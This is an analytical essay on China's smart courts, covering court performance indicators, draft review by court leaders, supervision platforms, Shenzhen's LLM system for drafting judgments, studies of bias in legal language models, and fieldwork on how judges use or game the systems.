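Court presidents have more at stake than judges, because their chances of promotion depend on their court's figures, and they pass the pressure down. Money doesn't seem to explain the pressure on judges. One manager told Fan that the difference in pay between good and bad performers was about 1,000 yuan a year, and that colleagues took turns receiving the awards.

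The indicators can also undermine supervision. Fan cites research finding that judges avoided reporting Four Types cases because supervision caused delays and lowered the share of cases they closed. This gives courts another reason to use software to flag such cases.

### Draft review since 2023

In 2023 the SPC began to promote draft review (*yuehe*), in which court leaders read certain judgments before the court issues them. The leaders check each judgment's procedure, reasoning, application of the law and consistency with other judgments. They also consider whether it will have the right legal, political and social effects. The court cannot print a judgment that requires review until a leader has agreed to it.

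Draft review covers far more than the Four Types. Leaders must read every draft judgment in some categories and a random sample in others. One city court in Fan's study divided the work as follows.

| Reviewer | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Head of division, or an authorised deputy | Cases outside the Four Types; random samples of at least 10%; drafts that judges submit voluntarily |
| Vice-president | Four Types cases; cases with major disagreements over the law or many complications; cases that a higher court sent back after a head of division had reviewed them |
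| President | Cases with a major impact on the city or the country; cases that a higher court sent back after a vice-president had reviewed them |

Heads of division and vice-presidents can also pass a case up to the next reviewer.

The SPC insists that draft review differs from the old approval system. Fan thinks it partly restores that system, because some judgments again need a leader's consent before the court can issue them. A leader who disagrees with a draft still cannot impose a result alone and has to take the case to the adjudication committee. But the panel can avoid the committee by changing its draft, and a busy judge may well prefer to.

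The official explanation is that the responsibility reform left judges with too few constraints and made leaders unwilling, afraid or unable to supervise them, so the quality of judgments suffered. Some of Fan's interviewees disagreed. One thought both quality and efficiency had improved since judges gained more power. Another, who ran trial management at a court, said draft review mainly taught young judges, who knew the law well but not how to look at a case politically.

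According to Fan, courts strengthened trial management in 1999, around 2010 and again in 2023, each time after judges had gained power. He compares this pattern to a stress reaction. The platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin date from the years when the SPC hoped software would let leaders find the few cases that needed their attention. The SPC has since returned to having leaders read drafts, which may mean it didn't think the software was enough. Fan doubts that courts can keep this up at a reasonable cost, since they have more cases than before and fewer layers of management.

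### Visible in one direction

Fan's main argument about the technology is that it makes judges visible to their supervisors without making supervisors equally visible to judges. Judges used to do much of their work in offices and on paper. Supervisors mostly saw the documents judges submitted, often only after the judges had made up their minds. Now both use the same platform, so a supervisor can look at a case at any time and review every recorded step. In 2021, courts created electronic files for almost 91% of new cases.

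Judges do not know whether anyone is looking, but they know that what a supervisor finds can affect their evaluation, career and even legal liability. Fan expects them to check their own behaviour as if someone were always looking, which is the point of his comparison with a panopticon. The software may react only when a judge departs from the preset standards. Judges can therefore feel its influence even in cases where no supervisor intervenes.

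The uniformity he warns of would come about because judges who mainly want to avoid an alert will follow the usual approach even when the purpose of the law is a reason to abandon it.

Fan's claim that visibility runs in one direction is right about the relationship between a judge and a leader, but it leaves out that someone may be watching the leader too. Papagianneas describes Yibin's records of its leaders as something for higher courts to review, and he mentions no way for judges to see who has opened their files. The records therefore make leaders visible to their own superiors, while judges are visible to everyone above them.

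Tools that serve other purposes can also give supervisors more information. Jiangxi's "judge e-assistant", a separate platform, drafts routine documents and reduces judges' workload. It also records every decision in a case, and managers can use these records for supervision. Fan reports, based on an interview about trial management in Jiangxi, that courts in one area make audio and video recordings of panels' deliberations, which are normally secret.

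Fan argues that online hearings and published judgments also exposed judges to scrutiny by litigants and the public, but he notes that courts have restricted access to judgments and data since 2023. He thinks it was natural for courts to strengthen internal supervision as public scrutiny declined.

Interviews with judges partly support this account. Faculti's *From hierarchical to panoptic control*, a summary of a study based on such interviews, reports that the state now monitors judges closely through indirect and ideological supervision rather than by dictating their decisions. The study found that this helped courts handle more cases with fewer judges. That benefit matters when comparing the platforms with the old system, in which leaders had to sign every judgment.

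Fan would limit the information that managers can collect and would use the platforms to give judges information they need. He would keep review by leaders in some cases. For example, a judge who plans to acquit a defendant may face pressure from other officials. Fan suggests letting the judge decide whether to bring in the leaders, so that the whole court faces that pressure.

### Control, fairness or protection

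Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automating Fairness?* that using algorithms to analyse judges' work could diminish the authority of the courts. They also doubt that the technology works as well as its reputation suggests, because the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They expect new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials. Fan's interviews suggest how one could arise: the SPC sees excellent indicators, while the people who produce them know that courts have manipulated the figures.

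Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, object that Stern and colleagues treat tighter hierarchy as an unwanted side effect when it may be the goal. They analysed the SPC's policy documents, rules and white papers, and courts' reports on their own systems. They argue that in these texts, an outcome is fair if it serves the Party's aims for society, and procedures exist to keep officials disciplined. On this view, a platform that helps leaders intervene in the right cases makes justice fairer. Hebei's courts described their monitoring platform as letting fairness shine through by locking the judiciary in a "systemic cage". Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, similarly argue that Chinese and common-law courts mean very different things by "fairness" and "transparency".

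The courts that built the platforms present them partly as a way to protect judges. Leaders may intervene only in certain cases and by certain means, and they must leave a record. The China Story also lists autonomy from unwanted interference among the aims of smart courts.

These positions are more compatible than they look. Papagianneas and Junius explain how officials justify the platforms, and say they did not study how the platforms work in practice. Stern and colleagues are concerned with the platforms' consequences, which could be harmful whether or not anyone intended them. A platform could also protect judges from a corrupt local leader while making them more obedient to the Party. A comparison by Xin He, reproduced in The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi*, points in that direction. Xin He finds that the reforms gave judges more power to decide cases, but also replaced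 personal loyalty to supervisors with institutional loyalty to the Party and made control over judges more direct and comprehensive.

It is still unclear whether judges have become freer to follow the law when someone powerful cares about the result. To help answer this, researchers would need the platforms' records of alerts, leaders' choices and successive drafts of each judgment. Courts adopted the platforms at different times, so researchers could also compare similar courts before and after adoption.

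If the platforms protect judges, drafts should change less often after a leader intervenes in cases where local officials or companies have an interest, and some leaders should have faced discipline because of what the platforms recorded. If the platforms mainly strengthen political control, drafts in sensitive cases should move towards what leaders want, and discipline should fall mostly on judges. The broader loss of authority that Stern and colleagues fear should also appear in ordinary cases. For instance, judges might ask for supervision more often or stop writing unusual judgments, even when no leader has intervened.

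These records would not include private conversations, so a fall in recorded interventions could mean that leaders had gone back to speaking with judges privately. Researchers would also have to ask judges, in confidence, how often a superior still speaks to them about a case outside the platform.

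## Language models that draft judgments

The systems described so far advise judges, check their work or record it, but since 2024 some courts have also had software that drafts part of a judgment. On 28 June 2024 the courts of Shenzhen, a city of 17 million people next to Hong Kong, launched a system built around an LLM. Its core function is to draft the reasoning of a judgment, the part that explains why one side wins. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) say this was arguably the first time any court had used an LLM systematically for that purpose.

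### How the Shenzhen system works

Shenzhen's intermediate court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. The fullest account is Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who co-wrote the 2025 article. The court paid for the work and seconded 11 judges to it full-time. Liu compares them to product managers, because their main job was to make sure the software did what judges needed.

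Liu knows the system unusually well, but he is not a complete outsider. He has followed the project since its early days and interviewed about 20 judges and developers in the second half of 2024. According to the HKU Faculty of Law's page *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*, he also founded a legal data group at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, which now has a cooperation agreement with the court.

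The developers took a leading Chinese LLM and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on specialised texts. These included:

- all statutes, administrative regulations and SPC interpretations in force;
- judgments from China Judgments Online and the People's Court Case Library;
- legal books and articles;
- questions and answers from Fadawang, an internal site where court staff ask how to apply the law.

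At launch, the model had been trained on about two trillion Chinese characters and was about the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The developers have updated it several times since.

The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it doesn't rely on the model's memory for the law. Software first searches a legal database for relevant provisions, then gives them to the model along with the case.

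Before the hearing, the system reads the complaint, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and lists the disputed issues. It also proposes questions for the judge to ask, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. During the hearing, it records what the parties say and compares their statements. Fu Luqi, a senior judge quoted in Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, said that in a complex case the system had found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, and she then asked about them. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasons for it.

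These functions belong to a larger system that covers 85 steps, from filing onwards. According to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), the system points out doubtful matters for the judge to resolve, drafts the judgment to fit the judge's chosen result, and records corrections. It also monitors each stage of the case and warns of potential problems. A judge who uses it for help with writing is therefore also using a supervision platform, as with Jiangxi's "e-assistant".

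The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative cases. In 2026 the court added an agent, a program that plans its own steps towards a goal. A judge can ask the agent a question about a case, and it works out how to find the answer in the file.

The court and two research institutes published guidelines for such agents in April 2026. SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* lists four risks: an agent may take over core decisions, misunderstand its instructions, depart from legal procedure, or leak data and act without authorisation. The guidelines forbid courts from delegating decisions to agents, giving them unvetted data, using uncertified components or bypassing the safeguards. The ban on delegating decisions will be the hardest to apply, because a judge who asks an agent which party's evidence is stronger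 has not delegated the decision, but the answer may determine it.

### From Shenzhen to other courts

The SPC has built the system's functions into its national case-handling platform. As of September 2026, 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were piloting them, and the SPC planned to expand the pilot gradually, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). Shenzhen's courts had used the system in more than 600,000 cases. That would be most of their civil and commercial cases over two years, if they kept closing them at the rate of summer 2024.

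Liu expects the expansion to be expensive. Many Shenzhen judges resisted the system at first because it took effort to learn, and most accepted it only after trying it. Courts in central and western China often have lighter caseloads, so they have less to gain, and some still lack complete electronic files for a model to read. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) adds that few other places have as many technology companies and skilled staff as Shenzhen.

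The SPC also introduced its own language model, the Faxin Legal Foundation LLM, in November 2024. According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), a Tsinghua University laboratory and ModelBest, a company that came out of the university, developed it for the SPC's publishing house. Its training data come from four databases: China Judgments Online, the People's Court Case Library, the Faxin legal database and Fadawang. The marketing material promises a "correct political orientation" as well as reliable law. Sprick found no information about how the SPC had tested the model.

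Sprick cites the official 2023 report on court informatization, according to which 98% of courts used generative AI. Those courts cannot have been using anything like the Shenzhen system, which did not exist yet. The figure may include older software that fills in standard documents from templates.

### The judge decides and the model explains

Liu and Li describe a pattern with three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
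2. The model writes reasons for that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasons and issues the judgment.

They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges, not machines, are responsible for judgments. The SPC's president repeated that rule in his work report of March 2026, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Liu also told Yicai that AI cannot yet assess the facts of a case from complex evidence, and that the pattern will hold for at least ten years. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because language models are improving too quickly to forecast their limits ten years ahead. But a judge who signs a judgment and is responsible for it may still have done little of the thinking behind it.

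The pattern also leaves out what happens before the first step. By the time judges reach their initial decision, they may have read the model's summary of the facts, worked from its list of issues and asked its questions at the hearing. In the case of the 75-year-old pedestrian who walked onto a crossing against a red light, the summary might cover the collision, the broken hip and the osteoporosis but leave out the light. The judge may then award full compensation and sincerely regard the decision as their own, and the model would write good reasons for it based on the same incomplete facts.

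A judge can prevent this by reading the file, but the summary saves time only if the judge reads less of the file than before.

### How a draft can entrench a mistake

Liu and Li are most concerned about the second step. They argue that a model that writes reasons for whatever the judge has decided may reinforce the judge's existing beliefs, including any errors or biases.

Suppose the pedestrian had crossed on a green light, as in Guiding Case 24. The judge is at first inclined to cut the award by 25%, because the experts attributed that share of the injury to the bone condition. A judge who has to write the reasons must find a legal ground for the cut. The obvious ground is the victim's fault, but frailty doesn't count as fault. On seeing this, the judge may look up the guiding case and change the decision. A judge who uses the model enters the result and gets several well-organised paragraphs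 supporting it, and then has to find the flaw in a finished argument after already agreeing with its conclusion.

The draft in this example can select the facts that favour the cut and omit the rest without stating anything false. The model takes the judge's bias and returns it in more persuasive form, even if it has no bias of its own. Liu calls this the "echo of bias". He thinks a better model may make the problem worse, because its arguments have fewer weak points that might make the judge stop and think. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), he partly blames convenience, since judges can easily direct a model to write anything and may therefore think less thoroughly.

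This argument assumes that judges correct themselves when they write. Some surely do, but lawyers are also good at defending a conclusion they reached for other reasons. Liu and Li themselves published an article in 2019 on the legal techniques judges use to rationalise biased decisions. If judges write mostly to justify themselves, having a model do the writing removes less of a safeguard than the argument suggests.

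The system could also challenge the judge's view instead of repeating it. Shenzhen's software already flags doubtful points, and a capable model given Guiding Case 24 could flag the 25% cut if its instructions allowed it to. A court could also have the model write the best case for the side likely to lose before the judge settles on a result. This would take little computing time but give the judge more to read.

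Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. In June 2026 Liu told Yicai that the echo was still more a researcher's worry than an established effect. The hypothesis is plausible, but the Shenzhen system is not proof of it.

A larger test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give 200 judges the same file, with a legally irrelevant detail that tends to mislead, and record each judge's initial decision. Half would then write their own reasons, and half would revise a draft from the model. Suppose 40 judges in each group start with the wrong result. If 12 of the writers change their minds but only 6 of the revisers do, the drafts have prevented about six corrections per 100 judges. A third group could receive drafts for both results, to test the remedy.

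Since the system logs corrections, the court could also count how often judges change the result after seeing a draft, and how often they issue the draft almost unaltered. These counts would show whether judges revise much in the third step. They would not prove that drafts entrench errors without a comparison group of judges who write without AI drafts.

### Testing the productivity figures

The court's main figure, reported in Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, is that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 (50%) more than in 2024. This compares two years in the same courts, so the increase also reflects everything else that changed, such as the number and type of cases, the staff, and the pressure to meet the SPC's new performance indicators.

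Other courts could serve as a control group. Zheng reports that Shenzhen's judges handled 261 more cases than the average in Guangdong province, which puts that average at 483. A better comparison is with the growth in the provincial average between 2024 and 2025. If judges without the system also handled many more cases, most of Shenzhen's increase has another cause. AsiaNews compares Shenzhen's 744 with the 2024 national average of 354, but Shenzhen's judges were already far above the national average that year.

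The baseline is also uncertain. In the year of the launch, Newsgd reported that the city had 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge, but the court's figures now imply 495 for 2024. One figure may count cases received and the other cases closed, or they may be averages over different groups of judges. Measured from 600, the increase to 744 is 24%, about half the headline figure.

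Earlier figures, for civil and commercial cases in the first three months after the launch, have a similar problem. Newsgd reports that the courts closed 87,000 cases, 31% more than a year before, and that each judge closed 49 a month, 48.5% more. Output per judge can grow faster than total output only if the number of judges falls. The last row of the table gives the number of judges these figures imply, which is the monthly total divided by the monthly output per judge.

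| July to September | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | about 66,400 | 87,000 | +31% |
| Cases closed per judge per month | 33 | 49 | +48.5% |
| Implied number of judges | about 670 | about 590 | −12% |

Perhaps some judges moved to other work, or the court changed whom it counted as a civil and commercial judge. If only the definition changed, the 31% is the better measure of how much more work the judges did. Even 31% is a lot to attribute to software in its first three months, when many judges were still reluctant to use it.

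The time saved on drafting provides another check. Newsgd reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat, the system had helped draft 160,000 documents by March 2025. Saving 55 minutes on each would save about 147,000 hours in total, or 125 hours for each of the 1,173 judges. Over nine months of eight-hour days, that is about 8% of a judge's working time, enough to handle about 9% more cases. This estimate is generous because judges still have to revise the drafts.

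To handle 50% more cases, a judge must spend a third less time on each. Judges probably used the system more after March 2025, and it also saves time on reading files and preparing hearings, but to reach a third, those savings would have to be several times larger than the savings on drafting. Liu also found that judges who specialise in small-loan cases had little interest in the system, because such cases rarely need complex reasoning. A court can close large numbers of simple cases quickly, so a change in the mix of cases could easily raise the average.

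Oversight also depends on how much time a judge has for each case. A judge with 744 cases a year and about 250 working days finishes roughly three cases a day. That leaves less than three hours per case, including the hearing and checking the draft against the file.

The Secretariat also reports that cases closed 38 days sooner on average and that the appeal rate fell by 24%. Better reasoning might persuade more losing parties to accept a judgment, but the appeal rate could also fall if the judgments were no better. The SPC's new indicators, which can give judges a reason to avoid appeals, came fully into force in the same year as the system. The system also gives mediators legal advice and similar cases, and a dispute that ends in a settlement produces no appeal.

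The system may still save time. Most of the judges Liu spoke to started using it often once they had tried it, which they would be unlikely to do if it slowed them down. Measuring how much time it saves would take a randomised trial, like the one that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran with 1,559 judges in Pakistan. The SPC could run one at little extra cost by randomly choosing which courts get the system next.

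### Finding the right law

Researchers have tested many language models on Chinese cases, but not the Shenzhen system. The test closest to that system's work is *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models real traffic accident cases and had them name the type of claim, identify the disputed issues, give reasons and determine the result, in that order.

The models did much worse when they had to build on their own earlier answers than their results on each separate stage would suggest. If a model gets each of four stages right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. In Shenzhen a judge can correct a mistake between stages, before it affects later ones, so the judge's check on the summary and the list of issues is at least as important as the check on the final draft.

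The models persistently struggled to cite the right articles of law. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of these citations with the F1 score, which penalises both missing articles and irrelevant ones. Suppose the court cited five articles and the model cites four, three of which match. The model's precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or 0.67. Sprick reports a similar weakness on LawBench, another Chinese test, where models predicted sentences and calculated damages well but did much worse when they had to cite or apply specific articles.

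Liu, by contrast, told Yicai that models hardly ever invent law when they retrieve it from a statute database, and that many judges who used the system agreed. Both findings can be right, because retrieval ensures that an article exists and that its wording is accurate, but not that it governs the case. A real article that doesn't apply is harder to spot than an invented one.

Liu's second reason for confidence is that Chinese judgments cannot cite past cases in their reasoning, so the model has less to retrieve. This is overstated, since courts may quote guiding cases and must respond in writing when a party cites a library case. To draft such a response, a model has to compare the facts of two cases, which is harder than quoting a statute.

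### Bias and public opinion

*LLMS on TRIAL* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat people equally. Its dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of case facts. Versions of the same case differ in a single detail, such as a characteristic of the defendant or the sex of the defence lawyer, and the model judges each version separately. The details fall into 65 categories.

Hu and colleagues found inconsistency, bias and unequal accuracy between groups across the 16 language models they tested. A model that proposes 12 months for a man and 14 for a woman on otherwise identical facts is inconsistent. If it gives women longer sentences across thousands of such pairs, it is also biased. The bias was most pronounced for demographic details. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer, and neither Chinese nor foreign models did better.

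Models with more accurate predictions also tended to be more biased. This may be because "accurate" here means close to what real courts decided, so an accurate model, like a predictive sentencing aid, also copies any bias in their judgments. The same would apply to a drafting model trained on millions of past judgments.

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested whether public anger can sway a model. They took 10,000 labour judgments from 2019 to 2021, removed the courts' reasoning and decisions, and asked five models how much the employer should pay. Then they asked again with figures on public opinion in the prompt, such as the share of negative comments about a topic on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The table shows how much higher the models' average award was than the courts'.

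| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

All five models awarded too much without the comments and even more with them. The worst affected was farui-plus, a model built for legal work.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The figures are averages of percentages, so a few cases with very small real awards can dominate them. The study's measure of how much opinion amplifies a model's error is even less reliable, because it divides by the original error. If the court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model first said 10,001 and then 10,560, the measure would be 560, although the model's award rose by less than 6%. The reported average for farui-plus is about 560. In the tests behind the opinion figures,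 opinion replaced the original judicial context in the prompt, so part of the change may come from losing that context.

Both studies had the models decide cases, which the Shenzhen system is not supposed to do. Even when the judge chooses the result, a model's bias can affect which facts it includes in the summary, which questions it proposes and how it answers the judge's questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that bias could also enter through the judge, who might absorb the public mood and phrase a request emotionally, and the model would then respond to that wording. This would be a version of Liu and Li's echo. The court could look for such bias by running pairs of files that differ in one detail through its own system and comparing the summaries and drafts.

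### Errors in issued judgments

Neither Liu's interview with Yicai nor the reports by Newsgd and AsiaNews mention a published judgment containing a mistake that someone had traced to the model. Such a judgment would be the obvious evidence of failure. Liu considers the risk of invented facts very low in Shenzhen, though not zero.

This is only weak evidence that the system makes few mistakes, because readers can't tell from a judgment alone where an error came from. The 20 or more courts that cited a non-existent SPC opinion in 2020 did so without a language model. If a Shenzhen judgment cited the wrong article today, the model could have made the mistake, or the judge could have introduced it while revising a correct draft. Someone would have to compare the judgment with the draft to find out.

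The court could make that comparison for every judgment reversed on appeal, if it keeps the drafts. It would then know how many of the errors were in the model's draft and how many of those the judge had tried to fix. But this method would miss mistakes that nobody appeals. It would also tend to classify an entrenched error as the judge's own, because the judge chose the wrong result and the model only supplied reasons for it.

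## How judges use, ignore and adapt to the systems

In July 2022 Xu Jianfeng, the head of the SPC's information centre, and five co-authors described the smart courts in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, based on their account, that AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' average workload by over a third. The EurAsian Times went further, saying that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

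### What the 2022 claim amounts to

The journal's English text claims less. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) write in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* that every judge can access the systems from their desktop, which doesn't show how many judges used them. They also write that smart courts can reduce judges' clerical work, not their whole workload, by more than 30%. If clerical tasks took up 40% of a judge's day (an invented figure), a 30% cut would free 12% of the day. The passage gives no baseline or method for the 30% figure.

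Another figure became larger when it was repeated. Xu and colleagues say that the smart courts saved the public 200,000 person-years of travel between 2019 and 2021. Chen gives the saving as 1.7 billion working hours, which comes to 8,500 hours per person-year, or more than 23 hours a day. The total would be 400 million hours if a working year were 2,000 hours.

The rules of the time don't support a duty to consult AI on every case either. In 2022 judges had to search for similar cases only in certain kinds of case, and they could reject what they found. That December, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) still listed markedly reducing judges' clerical work as a goal for 2025. Courts may already have reduced that work, but the SPC evidently thought it should fall further.

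Xu and colleagues say that the main difficulty with such systems is getting people to use them, rather than building them. Yet the national score they report, which rose from 72 in 2017 to 88 in 2020, measures how well courts have built their smart courts, not how much people use them. There is little evidence of use from other sources.

### Tools that judges leave alone

The earliest feedback comes from Meng Yu and Guodong Du, two Chinese legal writers who talked to judges using similar-case push and reported the results in The Diplomat in 2019. They don't say how many judges they spoke to, or in which courts. The judges found the pushed cases too different from their own to be much use. Experienced judges didn't need the system, though newer ones were willing to learn from it. Five years later, Xiao, Ji and Niu, writing from inside a Shanghai court, were still listing faults in similar-case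 push.

*Practical Problems and Solutions in the Construction of Smart Courts* (Ye Yanjie, 2022) gives a fuller account of judges not using the systems. Ye studied an intermediate court and its 21 basic courts in "B City", the capital of a populous western province. In 2017 the intermediate court had promised to use "military-style management" to push routine work on its systems, and by early 2020 it was running 52 of them. The head of its technology office told Ye that judges seldom used the similar-case search because it worked badly. Judges wanted similar cases, but the search returned old and imprecise results, so they often turned to other providers.

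Ye also reprints the court's internal counts of how often each court used certain systems. The most relevant count is for a smart electronic case-file system, which supplies the digital files that advisory tools read but is not itself an advisory tool. The breakdown below groups the 21 basic courts by how many cases each handled in the system.

| Cases in the smart case-file system | Courts, March 2018 | Courts, February 2019 |
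|---|---|---|
| System not used | 17 | 1 |
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 999 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 or more | 4 | 11 |

In 2019, 20 of the 21 courts had the system installed, but four of them had put fewer than ten cases through it, including two that had put through only one. At one of the courts that had used the system early, the number of cases put through it had fallen from 17,598 to 1,223.

Ye concludes that a year of hard promotion did little for many systems, but the tables do show some growth. Loans from the electronic archive in the basic courts, for example, rose from 479 to 7,616. A few entries are identical in both months, so the court may have carried old totals forward. The counts are therefore better evidence of which courts used a system at all than of how fast use grew.

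B City doesn't seem to have been unusual. According to a 2018 SPC document that Ye quotes, even systems the SPC had repeatedly stressed were poorly promoted and produced poor results. Zuo Weimin, a law professor, published a sceptical essay in 2019. According to Ye, it was about the gap between the enthusiastic talk about legal AI in China and its limited use in practice. In a 2020 article that Ye quotes, Zuo acknowledged that judicial AI had achieved something, but said the successes were isolated and most applications had fallen short of what their developers or users expected.

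Part of the explanation is that the people who chose the systems did not have to use them. Higher courts imposed half of B City's 52 systems, mostly to get complete and timely data, whereas the lower courts wanted help with deciding cases. The city's draft five-year plan described this mismatch as a problem, along with software companies assigning too few staff to the project. The court deleted the discussion of problems from the final version, so other courts' published plans are not good evidence that their systems work.

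### Clerical work first

The judges in The Diplomat most wanted software that would read the file and write the judgment. Some courts in Fujian were already trying this on batches of nearly identical disputes, such as credit card debts. The judges wanted relief from writing rather than a second opinion, and courts' later use of AI seems to have followed that demand. In March 2026 Caixin reported that Chinese courts used AI mainly to review files, produce transcripts, retrieve cases and draft documents.

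It makes sense that judges would accept help with transcripts first. A judge who was in the courtroom can spot a wrong word, and correcting it doesn't affect who wins. To check a suggested criminal sentence, the judge has to work out the right one independently, so the suggestion saves no time.

The line between clerical help and advice is not firm, though. Summarizing a file is clerical work, but a summary that omits the deciding fact can influence the judgment. Some tools also add to the clerical work. Ye found that smart court products had brought staff new tasks and management demands without fundamentally easing their caseload.

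### Complying on paper in An County

The most detailed fieldwork on a single court is in Zhang Qichen's *Dividend Differences and Organisational Disorder* (2025). From August 2022 to September 2023, Zhang observed and interviewed staff in the basic court of "An County", a pseudonym for a county of more than a million people in north China, and returned in January 2024 and April 2025. The article quotes several judges and managers but doesn't give the number of interviews. Zhang focused more on which departments benefited from the technology than on whether it worked.

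The court's systems had largely taken their present form by 2019. They covered filing, trial and enforcement, which is when the court makes a losing party pay.

| An County court, civil cases | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 4,806 | 8,787 | 16,227 | 17,009 |
| Days to process a filing | no figure | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Days to decide a case | 94.7 | 78.5 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
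| Cases closed per judge | 73 | 217 | 366 | 407 |
| Days to close an enforcement case | 178.1 | 115.3 | 66.2 | 113.5 |
| Enforcement cases fully carried out | 16% | 18% | 46% | 34% |

Between 2019 and 2024, filing became 66% faster, trials 49% faster and enforcement 1.5% faster. Zhang gives 51% for trials, but that is the share of the original time that remained. Enforcement results varied from year to year, and the 1.5% depends heavily on the final year. Up to 2023, the improvement was 43%. The share of cases fully carried out also nearly doubled over the five years.

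Zhang's explanation is that filing and much of a civil trial can take place on a screen, but enforcement can't. Software can freeze the ownership record of a car, but someone still has to find the car, which the debtor may have hidden. The three departments also handle cases in sequence. If trial judges send 400 cases a month to enforcement officers who can finish 300, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and faster trials make it grow faster. In 2022, 53% of civil first-instance cases went on to enforcement, more than twice the share in 2018. Zhang thinks the share rose partly because judges saved time by leaving out explanations that might have persuaded the losing side to accept the result.

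The same technology let higher courts rank the lower ones by speed, and the enforcement department adapted to the ranking. Staff first ran every debtor through the SPC's online asset search. If they found money, they took it and closed the case, often within a week. If they found none and the creditor couldn't supply a lead, they usually ended the current round of enforcement, which suspends the case but lets the court count it as closed. One enforcement judge told Zhang that this was the only way to close a case quickly. The court also took about three weeks on average to register applications.

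All of this followed the rules and looked good in the figures, but creditors were less satisfied. In 2018, about 4 in every 1,000 enforcement cases led to a petition, a complaint to the authorities outside the normal appeal process. By 2024, the rate had risen to 61 in every 1,000. The cases that people petitioned about in 2022 had closed in 74 days on average, compared with the department's average of 83.

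The court's own reviewers increasingly agreed with the complaints, finding fault with the handling of 29 of the 135 enforcement cases that drew petitions in 2022 and 133 of the 264 in 2024. Petitioning also worked, because a single unresolved petition could drop the court from the province's top ten to below 100th. Some debtors' hidden assets turned up soon after a creditor complained. The officers had evidently been able to find these assets but had no reason to look beyond the online search.

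An County's court is only one court, and its caseload nearly doubled as Zhang's figures diverged. That increase might have strained enforcement even without new software. Most of the technology was also online filing, databases and performance monitoring rather than AI advice. But the fieldwork explains how a court can use a system in every case and still do less of what the system is for. This differs from the low use that Jiangxi's high court admitted, and usage counts would not show it.

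### Following the system for cover

The online asset search also appealed to enforcement judges because, under the SPC's rules, a search that finds nothing gives them a lawful basis for suspending the case. A judge who stops there is protected, even if a visit to the debtor's village would have found a lorry. This is the closest thing in the fieldwork to judges following a system to avoid blame, although the search only shows what is in its databases and makes no recommendations.

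Chinese scholars have mostly argued without data about whether judges do the same with AI advice. In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, Papagianneas (2021) reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts that he collected in November 2019. Only six included a case study, a survey or visits to courts. About 80% of the writers worked at universities and 17% in the judiciary.

Scholars disagree about how digital records affect judges' responsibility. Gao expects judges to shirk less, because the record shows who took which decision at every step. Ji replies that a judge can still shift responsibility by deferring to the algorithm or blaming it. Long and Cheng add that closer supervision matters little if judges rely on AI to decide. Cheng also expects officials to game evidence-checking systems by submitting just what the software requires for a guilty verdict.

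Ji's side seems to have the stronger argument, because a log can show that a judge accepted a suggestion at 10:42 but not that the judge considered it. Gao is right, however, about judges who reject suggestions. The same log makes their rejections easy to find, so it puts more pressure on judges who disagree with the system than on those who accept its suggestions.

### What each choice costs the judge

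In this example, a judge's superiors can see what the software suggested. The table uses made-up points to show how bad each outcome is for the judge: 2 for having to explain a departure from the suggestion, 4 for a reversal on appeal after following it, and 10 for a reversal after departing from it. For simplicity, we assume the appeal court always catches the mistake.

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
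|---|---|---|
| Judge follows it | 0 | 4 |
| Judge departs from it | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 |

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is right. The average penalty is 4(1 − *p*) points for following it and 2 + 10*p* points for departing from it. The penalty for following is lower whenever *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. A judge who is 80% sure that the software is wrong would therefore do better to follow it, with an average penalty of 3.2 points instead of 4. If both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and nobody asked for an explanation, the judge would follow only suggestions that were more likely right than wrong.

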